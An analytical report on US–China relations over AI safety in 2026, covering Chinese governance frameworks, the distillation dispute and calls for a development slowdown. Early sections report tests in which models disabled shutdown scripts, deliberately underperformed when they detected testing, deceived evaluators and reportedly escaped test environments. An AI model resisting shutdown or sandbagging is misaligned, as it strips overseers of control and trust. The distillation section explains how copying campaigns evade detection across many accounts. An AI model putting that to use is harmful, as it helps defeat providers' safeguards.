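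Comparing a new model with existing ones makes some sense, since it adds less danger if people can already download one just as capable. But this test gives a foreign competitor limited assurance, because if every developer used it, each risky release would make the next one easier to justify.

### What the state and Chinese researchers have said

Official Chinese documents have become more specific about losing control of AI. The first AI Safety Governance Framework, in September 2024, said only that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made preventing loss of control a principle of governance, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the 2025 version was also the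 first authoritative Chinese document to discuss the risks of open-weight models.

TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published the third version, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), on 14 September 2026. It cites industry reports of models that disabled the script meant to shut them down, and of others that noticed they were being tested and deliberately did worse. It also mentions models that reportedly broke out of a test environment and into real systems outside. The framework warns that models may deceive evaluators and hide their abilities. Its preface says that AI has begun to show a "self-accelerating" pattern of improving itself, and that whether this could outrun human control needs attention and vigilance.

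The framework is guidance, so a company can ignore it without breaking the law. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), expects regulators to use it as a benchmark anyway. Companies and research institutes helped write it under the CAC's direction. Binding rules may soon cover some of its concerns, because China has begun drafting a compulsory national standard on the safety of AI agents, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*.

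Chinese researchers have also begun to publish tests of domestic models. In October 2026 Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, reported on 34 evaluations of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. The model did better than earlier versions on several tests. But when warned that shutdown was imminent, it disabled the shutdown software in 39 percent of trials, which fell to 2 percent when Fangcun explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, according to Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). Fangcun received no funding or special access from DeepSeek, and it warned that the model often seemed to detect that it was being tested.

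Concordia AI published similar results in late November. A DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script 40 percent of the time without the provider's safeguards and 12 percent of the time with them. The higher figure matters more for an open-weight model, since users can run it without those safeguards.

The authorities evidently tolerate such work. The state newspaper Global Times interviewed Fangcun's leaders, including its chief scientist, Dong Yinpeng, who said AI might help develop its own successors (Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*). Fangcun's chief executive was careful to say that the problems were common to large models and not specific to DeepSeek. Even so, a foreign developer studying how a DeepSeek model behaves can now start from Chinese tests and ask DeepSeek what it has done about the problems they found.

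### Two meanings of safety

Participants in unofficial talks disagree about how far apart the two countries are. Brian Tse of Concordia AI told CNA, in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ over "how risks are framed and prioritised". The participant who wrote for Geopolitechs was struck by how differently the two sides understand the term "AI safety". Both can be right, since Tse was describing experts, while the Geopolitechs writer was also describing Chinese policymakers and people in industry.

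Language causes some of the trouble, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. A document on AI *anquan* can therefore cover runaway agents, hacking and political stability together. Framework 3.0 lists foreign export controls that cut off chips and software as a safety risk, while American officials defend the same controls as protecting national security.

The order of priorities also differs. In an essay published on 13 September, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, put deepfakes, influence operations and other threats to social stability first and hacking second. He did not mention human extinction, which was then dominating the American debate.

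Each side also suspects that the other uses the word for its own purposes. According to Geopolitechs, some Chinese observers think the United States proposes guardrails when its lead is small and turns to pressure when its lead is large. They also fear that joint safety tests could become a way to collect intelligence on Chinese companies. Those companies would probably refuse tests that need access to a model's internals or training data, but promises are hard to verify without such access. This objection is weaker for open-weight models, which American testers can already download. In comments collected by AI Safety China, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warned against treating AI security as "an all-purpose justification" for restricting open-source models, scientific exchange and the movement of talent. She was writing about relations with the United States, but her warning would also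 apply to China's own travel rules.

Different vocabulary can also make similar work hard to recognise. Thorbecke cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who argues that many Westerners underestimate China's progress on AI that improves itself, partly because Chinese researchers use other terms for it. Tang's memo, for instance, named "fully self-training AI models" as one of Zhipu's priorities for the next two years. An American searching Chinese company statements for "recursive self-improvement" could easily miss that.

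Companies could get around much of this by discussing particular behaviours instead of safety in general. Resistance to shutdown is a good candidate. Framework 3.0 describes it, two Chinese groups have measured it, and some American experts in the unofficial talks have proposed building an off switch into frontier systems. Engineers from either country can report how often a model disabled the switch without agreeing on a definition of safety.

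### Beijing's preferred forum

The choice of forum could matter as much as the agenda. Framework 3.0 calls for international cooperation through the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in July 2025. The framework describes the organization as an authoritative and open platform. China also wants the United Nations to play the main role in governing AI. In September 2026, its foreign ministry said that "no single country or enterprise" could develop effective solutions alone, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

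A closed forum for American and Chinese developers would fit this policy badly. Geopolitechs reports a worry that an exclusive arrangement with Washington would weaken China's claim to speak for developing countries. Chinese companies might get permission more easily for a meeting that was open to others or passed its results to an international body. The Trump administration rejects global governance of AI, so participants might have to describe the same meeting to Beijing as a contribution to international rules and to Washington as a way to prevent accidents.

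### Does needing permission make a company useless?

If Chinese officials decide who may attend and what they may reveal, an American developer might learn only what the US government could hear from the Chinese government directly. State media encourage this view by treating companies as national representatives. When the UN Security Council invited DeepSeek and Moonshot to speak in September, experts quoted in *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026) presented the invitation as a sign of China's commitment to global AI governance.

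The argument is too strong, because officials cannot pass on what they do not know. DeepSeek's engineers would know why their model failed a test, but a regulator may not, even after inspecting the training data. A company representative who is permitted to attend also still makes many small choices, such as whether to admit that a result was surprising. If company leaders merely repeated the official line, they would have talked about loss of control more than they have.

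Chinese companies' need for government permission makes contact with them unreliable. They may be available only when the two governments are getting on, but dialogue between companies would be most valuable when official talks have stopped.

### Is a Chinese promise worth more?

State control could also make Chinese companies' promises more reliable, because a company that breaks a promise its ministry supports risks displeasing officials who can obstruct its business. An American company can drop a promise when its business changes, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause.

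The stag hunt described earlier shows how much this could help. A developer with five rivals that decide independently has to be about 92 percent sure that each will be careful. If three of the five are Chinese and Beijing effectively decides for all of them, the developer faces three separate decisions instead of five. It then needs to be only about 87 percent sure of each, since 0.87 cubed is roughly two thirds. But all three Chinese companies would rush together if Beijing changed its mind.

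So far there is little sign that official backing makes companies keep their commitments. The three Chinese signatories of the Seoul Commitments missed their deadline for a framework, but this is only a partial test of official backing because the ministry had not sponsored those commitments. No company is publicly known to have been penalized for breaking China's own commitments. Framework 3.0 calls the promotion of AI innovation the first priority, so officials may not want to hold back a leading company over a voluntary promise. California's law on frontier developers now gives some American promises official backing as well.

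The table lists evidence that would help to settle both questions.

| Evidence | What it would suggest | Public record so far |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company gives a foreign developer a test result that its government has not released | The company adds something to official talks | No known case |
| Companies keep meeting foreigners when relations worsen | Contact does not depend entirely on the government | Mixed: several received foreign experts in May 2026, but companies declined to meet advisers to the US Congress in July |
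| Chinese companies disagree with one another in front of foreigners | They are speaking for themselves | No known case on safety |
| Regulators punish a company for breaking a voluntary promise | The promise has official backing | No known case |
| A voluntary promise becomes a compulsory rule | Officials take such promises seriously | Some precedent from AIIA; the standard on agents is still a draft |
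| A company withholds a model because of its own threshold | The promise affects what the company does, with or without state backing | DeepSeek's policy is too new to judge |

DeepSeek's next major model could provide some of this evidence. If the company offers the model online but withholds the weights, and explains which result led it to do so, foreign developers will learn something they could not have learned from any official statement. If it releases the weights despite a result that crosses one of the red lines, Chinese regulators' reaction will show how much official backing matters.

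## How has the dispute over copying American models affected relations between the companies?

OpenAI and Anthropic accuse several leading Chinese developers of using disguised accounts to copy the abilities of American models. In September 2026, three US security agencies made the same accusation against six companies, at least four of which had signed the Chinese AI Safety Commitments. The dispute has made the companies warier of showing each other how their models behave, and rival American companies now work together against the Chinese developers they would need to talk to. The two governments have continued to discuss AI safety despite the dispute.

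### How distillation works

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A developer with no inside access to the teacher can do it in four steps:

1. Write many tasks in a subject where the teacher is strong, such as coding.
2. Send them to the teacher and save its answers, with the reasoning behind them if possible.
3. Throw out the poor answers.
4. Train the student to give the remaining answers when it gets the same tasks.

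Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described a small project of this kind in November 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model and trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen on the resulting 10,750 examples, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation in The Straits Times.

The teacher can also score the student's attempts at a task, and the developer then trains the student to score higher.

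Developers routinely distil their own models, using a larger "teacher" model's outputs to train a smaller, cheaper "student". They can see the probability the teacher assigned to each possible next word, which gives the student more to learn from than the finished text does. Outsiders usually get only the text, and most companies hide the model's full reasoning, so some outsiders ask the teacher to reconstruct the reasoning behind an answer it has already given.

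American companies object mainly to copying without permission. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to build competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic has a similar rule. American companies also object on safety grounds. A copy is trained on answers its developer collects from the original model, and a collection of coding answers contains few refusals of dangerous requests. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) warns that the copy can therefore gain strong coding skills with little of the original's safety training. The copying company can add its own safeguards, so the danger depends on how well it does that.

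### Why it is hard to detect

A single request rarely reveals that the sender is distilling a model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. Any business customer might send that prompt, but it becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations, all targeting the same narrow skill.

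Anthropic then looks for links between the accounts, such as shared payment methods, related internet addresses and synchronized requests. It says these clues and other data attached to the requests let it trace some accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek.

Anthropic told two senators in June 2026 that operators linked to Alibaba had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. Spreading requests across that many accounts makes each account look ordinary, because the average is only about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily exceed.

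Many of the requests pass through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide customers' locations. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixing distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. A Chinese programmer who only wants help with code might use the same reseller. SCSP, an American think tank, treats distillation as a serious threat in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), but accepts that using a transfer station does not prove it.

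### The accusations

OpenAI began raising concerns privately soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). In a memo to the House Select Committee on China on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American work. Seetharaman and Arámburo reported that OpenAI also said people using accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions.

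Anthropic published its own accusations 11 days later. It said DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models. The table also includes the later figure for Alibaba.

| Company | Claude exchanges that Anthropic attributes to it | Main abilities sought |
|---|---:|---|
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Software engineering; long tasks for agents |
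| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents; use of software tools |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agents; coding; computer use; vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning; grading; inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions |

DeepSeek is the company most closely associated with the dispute, but it accounts for about 0.3 percent of these exchanges. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

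The US government took up the companies' complaint in April. Michael Kratsios of the White House accused groups based mainly in China of "industrial-scale" copying, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The State Department then told its diplomats to raise the subject with other governments.

On 16 July Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that it said could compete with Anthropic's Fable 5. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) described Fable 5 as the most advanced model then widely available. On 22 July Kratsios said the US government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3, using an internal platform that switched between ways of reaching American models.

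Some American researchers doubted that distillation could explain K3. In SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026), Braden Hancock of the Laude Institute pointed out that Fable had been publicly available only since 1 July, leaving about two weeks to collect the data, train the model and release it. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI thought distillation mattered less as Chinese models improved and developers relied more on reinforcement learning. He argued that if copying answers were enough, everyone could easily catch up with K3 by training on its outputs. The timing is strong evidence against Fable being the main source of K3's abilities, but weaker evidence against a late round of training on a modest number of Fable's answers, since the Shanghai project needed only 10,750 examples.

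The broadest accusation came on 8 September, when the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies called distillation "the core — not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. They also disputed the claim that DeepSeek had trained a leading model for $5.6 million, because the figure left out the cost of distilled data. They thought the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* noted that this is a weaker claim than saying Beijing directed them.

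### The Chinese replies

China's commerce ministry first responded on 27 July, after the accusations against Moonshot. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), it said the charge had no evidence or legal basis. It argued that Chinese models appeared too soon after the American ones to be copies, and that some already led the world. It also accused Washington of a double standard, saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, though it named none.

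In response to the September advisory, the ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers use everywhere and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. In the Global Times article *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, Chen and Li (2026) added that the agencies had provided no evidence.

The charge of a double standard has some force, since American developers trained their own models on huge amounts of other people's copyrighted work, but a general defence of distillation does not answer the complaint about fake accounts. Some large American companies also worry about how far the government will restrict distillation. On 24 July Nvidia published a letter, co-signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, that defended distillation as an essential technique. The signatories wanted Washington to address unlawful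 extraction with targeted legal and commercial measures instead of sweeping restrictions, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026).

Chinese officials have been more flexible in private. US Commerce Department officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. The Chinese side defended distillation but said it was open to acting where the practice amounted to intellectual property theft, a US official told Reuters. The Chinese side made no concrete commitment.

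### What the public evidence shows

Anthropic has published totals and the kinds of evidence it used, but not the underlying account records. SCSP describes the totals as allegations by the company that nobody has independently verified. The September advisory makes the charges more specific by listing the models each company targeted and the routes it used, but outsiders still cannot check them.

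The Reuters investigation provides better public evidence that Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models, because much of it comes from the developers themselves. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. In an April 2025 paper, for example, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models. But the documents do not prove that Alibaba used fake accounts or that Moonshot copied Fable.

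It is much less certain how much the copying helped. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, also crediting better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Test scores cannot show who is right, because a model that learned from Claude and one that improved independently could get the same scores.

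The companies are unlikely to settle the dispute in court soon. A Chinese intellectual property specialist told Caixin Global that American companies had lobbied instead of suing because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. Osmonbekov (2026) reported that US export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation either.

### American companies join forces

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect distillation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). The Forum's sharing agreement covers attempts to gain unauthorised access to models, including who might be behind them and signs other companies can look for. The Forum's director told Congress that all six members had joined the agreement (Meserole, *The AI Security Landscape*, 2026).

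The American companies have a practical reason to cooperate, because a distiller that loses its Claude accounts can move to GPT or Gemini. A warning from Anthropic can therefore help OpenAI and Google. Anthropic said that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms, which helped it identify who was behind a campaign. A company also gives up little by warning the others, because a list of suspicious accounts reveals almost nothing about how to build a better model.

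This is good evidence that fierce commercial rivals can share sensitive security information when they face the same threat. Unfortunately, the threat here is the same Chinese companies that American developers would have to talk to about safety. A similar exchange between American and Chinese companies would have to start with a danger that neither side blames on the other, such as criminals using several companies' models to plan a cyberattack.

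The Forum's members do not agree on everything. Two of them, Microsoft and Meta, signed Nvidia's letter against sweeping restrictions. A Chinese company might therefore find it easier to begin safety talks with Microsoft or Meta than with Anthropic.

### Access bans and safety testing

Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict access to their services in China. Anthropic also refuses to sell Claude to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so a Chinese developer cannot become a customer by opening an office in Singapore.

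The distrust is mutual. China's national vulnerability database reported what it described as a backdoor in Claude, and Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model, according to Xiao.

Access bans make it harder for Chinese companies to check American companies' safety claims, since a Chinese team would have to evade Anthropic's restrictions to test Claude. Its work would also look suspicious, because safety tests can resemble the pattern Anthropic looks for when it tries to catch distillers, with thousands of similar questions about one ability and often requests for the model to explain its reasoning.

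One of the agencies' recommendations could make this problem worse. They advised American companies to subtly alter their models' answers, without telling the user, when they suspect distillation, though they also wanted companies to inform legitimate researchers. The Next Web raised the concern that ordinary customers could get worse answers by mistake. A Chinese tester who used Claude through a reseller could also publish misleading safety results without knowing that Anthropic had altered the answers.

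An American developer could give named Chinese testers a limited number of questions for an agreed test. A few thousand questions would be far fewer than the millions of exchanges in the accusations, but the Shanghai project began with only about 5,000 answers. The developer would therefore still have to choose questions whose answers had little value for training.

### Can safety talks be kept apart from the dispute?

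Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, has called illicit distillation "IP theft and industrial espionage" that helps an adversary's military and intelligence services. A company that believes this would struggle to justify meeting confidentially with the companies it accuses, and would have little reason to trust what they say about safety tests.

The accusations also involve individuals. Anthropic said that data from one campaign matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Some of them might be the obvious people to send to a technical discussion, but they could reasonably fear that an American company would use the meeting to gather more evidence. Bessent's July threat of sanctions would add to that fear.

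Others think the two countries can discuss safety despite the dispute. Xiao argued that they should cooperate while competing. But she warned that reciprocal accusations and restrictions could undermine the official dialogue, and asked both governments to avoid new sanctions just before a meeting. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua told Lim and Kok that an alert system for AI incidents would require both countries to accept that they are vulnerable, but not to build strategic trust first. In the same article, George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, suggested leaving distillation for later meetings, after the two sides had built some trust.

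Beijing has left room for this approach. The commerce ministry's July statement denied the accusations and called for more dialogue on AI. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, the state newspaper China Daily in September presented Amodei's complaints about distillation as part of an effort to hold China back, but still supported cooperation on risks neither country could manage alone.

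The official talks in New York went ahead 12 days after the September advisory, which shows that governments can keep the dispute separate from dialogue. Gizmodo's *U.S. Agencies Issue Stern Rebuke of China-Based AI Companies Over Alleged Distillation* suggested that the coming talks might explain the advisory's timing. Governments are used to negotiating with countries they accuse of spying, but a developer that thinks a competitor is stealing its product can refuse to meet.

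The dispute probably makes some kinds of safety exchange harder than others. American companies have good reason to refuse access to their models' hidden reasoning or large sets of answers, because both are useful for distillation. Incident warnings and discussions of who can delay a release carry much less risk. A company that receives a warning can also check its own systems without trusting the sender's motives.

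Some Chinese developers apparently want clearer rules on distillation. They have asked China's industry ministry where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection of training data begins, a person familiar with the discussions told Reuters. If the ministry published an answer, American companies could say whether they would accept the same distinction.

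## What happened when US AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026?

Four days after US security agencies accused six Chinese developers of distillation, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay arguing that AI was advancing too fast. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it within 48 hours. The companies had rarely been so united, but neither the US nor the Chinese government limited the pace of development. The White House adopted some of the checks on developers that Amodei wanted, and the two governments agreed on an incident channel that the companies supported but did not create.

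### What Amodei asked for

Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer because models were increasingly helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the July break-in at Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

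He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders to confirm that they had. He did not ask companies to stop training models. In 2023, he had seen little point in a slowdown because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Now he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan had three steps, which did not have to happen strictly in order:

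1. Every frontier developer would give outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately and asked governments to require it of other companies.
2. Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. They would need Washington's help, partly because of antitrust law.
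3. The United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying what those governments did.

According to *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion article in The New Indian Express, the third step had four levels for China. The lowest was a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons and the highest was a full pause. A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement fell between them. Amodei compared this limit to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their nuclear missiles. The article objected that satellites could count missiles, whereas a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. Embedded evaluators could tell the difference, but Beijing would have to let them in.

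Amodei also wanted tighter curbs on Chinese developers, including continued chip controls and stronger action against distillation. He agreed with Treasury Secretary Bessent that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the world. Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026) explains that democracies should therefore slow down only by the amount of their lead over Chinese projects.

That condition allows only a short slowdown. In December, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimated that China was six or seven months behind. On that estimate, American companies could provide about half of the shorter delay Amodei hoped for, and the rest would require Chinese restraint. His plan therefore depended on Beijing's cooperation more than listing it as the third step suggests.

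ChinaTalk's analysis also gives a reason to think Amodei's condition is too strict. Chinese developers save time by following American ones, through distillation, published research and proven methods. ChinaTalk estimated that without this help they would be 13 or 14 months behind. If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have fewer recent models to learn from, and the American lead might not shrink. But delaying releases would not slow companies' internal development, where recursive self-improvement happens. Limits on computing power or automated research would address that, but American companies would give up part of their lead.

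The New Indian Express also described a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models a race between a leader and a laggard. In one outcome, both would prefer to pause but fear the other will keep going, as in the stag hunt. In another, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to overtake it. The article argued that Amodei assumed Subversion and tried to prevent it with export controls. In the model, however, the laggard stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, not when it has fewer chips. A real chip shortage might still keep a laggard from overtaking. But if the model is roughly right, Amodei should have spent more of his essay on persuading Chinese developers of the danger. By the article's count, the essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing.

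### What the American companies agreed to do

Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote "I agree with Dario" and promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed towards the right path, though its details needed work.

People at these companies had already been discussing a slowdown. NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO On Slowing Down AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic called for slowing or suspending development in early June, and that Altman said in late July that developers might need to slow down voluntarily. Amodei and more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had also signed a petition asking the US government to help pace automated AI development. Altman said the subject had dominated recent discussions at OpenAI.

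In July, Musk had proposed that developers give competitors early access to new models to check for security risks, as Sharma reported in *From AI race to AI brakes* (2026). This proposal would have suited a dialogue between companies. American companies could share access with one another fairly easily, but offering it to Moonshot or Alibaba would be much harder while Anthropic and OpenAI restrict even their released models in China.

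OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to work on a standards body, and OpenAI confirmed the plan on 15 September. The plan grew out of Hassabis's July proposal for an organisation, funded mostly by industry, that would test the most powerful models before release, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which the American securities industry regulates its own brokers.

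Hassabis had wanted the US government to back the body, but the companies went ahead without that backing. Altman reportedly told OpenAI staff that they could not rely on the government to lead (Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*). As of 24 September, the three companies hoped to launch the body by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

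The body's provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would turn the three companies' public safety commitments into practical benchmarks and help developers test models before release. The companies had not decided whether it should also test models itself, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). They had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House AI adviser, to run it, and had also contacted Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. Both would be sensible choices for dealing with Washington, but the choices don't suggest that the companies were thinking much about Beijing.

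Meta's Mark Zuckerberg rejected industry-wide coordination and said each company should take responsibility for its own products. None of the supporters had publicly agreed to a specific speed. Altman had promised evaluators and Hassabis had backed a standards body, but "pacing the frontier" could mean a different delay at each company.

### Replies from Beijing and Washington

China's Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, responded on 14 September that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper sound global governance of AI. Forlini (2026), in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, took this as a sign that Xi had rejected a slowdown. But according to Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), Guo was answering a question about Amodei's claim that a Chinese advantage would threaten American security. His reply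 is good evidence that Beijing disliked being described as a danger, but weaker evidence of how it would respond to a slowdown that bound both countries equally.

State media were harsher. The same day, a China Daily editorial called the American companies' proposed coordination "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced" and said that a global safety framework without China "is not quite global", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. The club comparison was a little unfair, since Amodei had said openly that the second step of his plan was for companies in democratic countries and that China would come in at the third.

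The editorial accused the Americans of trying to slow China's progress, win favourable policies at home and keep investors enthusiastic. It also said that treating AI as a zero-sum race made it harder to cooperate on shared risks (Tom's Hardware). Also on 14 September, China published its Framework 3.0, which warns about the same self-improvement that alarmed Amodei. The two sides agreed more about the danger than about who should slow down.

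President Trump refused more plainly. He called warnings about AI "hoaxes" and wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He called Jensen Huang of Nvidia while Huang was speaking at a conference, and Huang put him on speakerphone. "Whatever Dario said this weekend won't stop our progress," Trump told the audience. Huang called the predictions of catastrophe irresponsible and unscientific.

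Trump's main argument was that "whoever wins AI, wins". Amodei had tried to answer this in advance by promising to protect the American lead. The language that offended Beijing was probably meant partly to reassure Washington, but it failed to do that.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, a former White House AI official, called the slowdown proposal "a regulatory capture", meaning the leading companies wanted rules that would protect them from competitors. Cohere's Aidan Gomez similarly accused the big American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety.

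The Chinese analysts Global Times interviewed largely agreed with Sacks. Liu Dian of Fudan University said audits and stricter testing would slow smaller companies more than the leaders, who could absorb the costs. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, pointed to Anthropic's plans to sell shares. The day before the essay appeared, reports said the company hoped to raise $100 billion at a valuation of around $2 trillion. Zhang thought a call for caution could make any later weakness in revenue look like responsible leadership.

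The companies' behaviour gave the critics some support. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra early in September. Anthropic had agreed to spend heavily on computing power, including more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years, and The Wall Street Journal noted that the company had not paused or slowed its own work. But the argument about the share sale is rather strained. A company takes a considerable risk with its valuation when it tells investors that its industry's products might soon take over the internet and that it wants to improve them more slowly.

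Amodei had expected the charge, and wrote in his essay that Anthropic had long supported regulation even though critics accused it of hype and regulatory capture. His better answer was the commitment to embedded evaluators, because it placed a burden on Anthropic before anyone else had agreed to accept it. Altman answered that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", and OpenAI's Chris Lehane asked the government to create formal standards and a regulator.

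In November, Amodei (2026) returned to the subject in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and proposed American legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and controls on the overall pace. He said Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and taken other first steps towards following these principles voluntarily, and that it had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. The blogger thezvi replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes does not. He also objected that a company trying to set a good example while in the lead speeds up the race it wants to slow.

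In his November essay, Amodei still wanted coordination with Beijing while "holding the line on export controls", and he warned against letting authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He also called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", although a full pause had been the top level of his September proposal for coordination with China.

### What Chinese companies and experts said

Chinese developers said little in public. The closest thing to a reply came from Huawei's Eric Xu, who thought Chinese companies might need to speed up, and DeepSeek's Liu Shengyu, who distrusted Anthropic and OpenAI. DeepSeek's December policy covers when to release a model, not how fast to improve one.

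Experts spoke more freely. Liang Huaixin of the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing told Global Times that the American demands exposed a desire to preserve technological hegemony. Babic, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, told Forlini that the essay was "self-serving editorializing" that conveniently appeared as the American lead was shrinking. George Chen of The Asia Group said Xi saw AI as a rare chance to shift the technological balance of power, and that China did not need American permission to speed up or slow down.

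These comments probably overstate Chinese hostility to the idea of a slowdown. Global Times is a state newspaper, and its article was written to show that the Americans had an ulterior motive. Concordia AI's staff were willing to discuss a coordinated slowdown when they visited the United States in October. A private conversation about a specific scheme may have been easier than a public reply to an essay that called for action against Chinese companies.

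### The Security Council session

The two sides had a chance to answer each other on 23 September, when France chaired a UN Security Council meeting on AI in New York. A European diplomat said the meeting was mainly meant to draw attention to the risk that AI could escape control in ways that threaten international security, and asked whether interacting algorithms could one day start a war (The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings the technology could slip*).

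DeepSeek and Moonshot were expected to brief the Council, according to a Reuters report cited by Zhang. But a French official had named only four outside speakers the day before: Yoshua Bengio, Altman, Amodei and Clement Delangue of Hugging Face, the last two speaking remotely (The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026)). News accounts of the session mention the same four and no Chinese company.

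If the Chinese companies chose not to speak, they gave up their best opportunity to answer Amodei and Altman directly. If Beijing kept them away, American developers have more reason to worry that a Chinese company will drop out of a private meeting at short notice. The organisers may also have changed the programme for reasons unrelated to the companies or Beijing.

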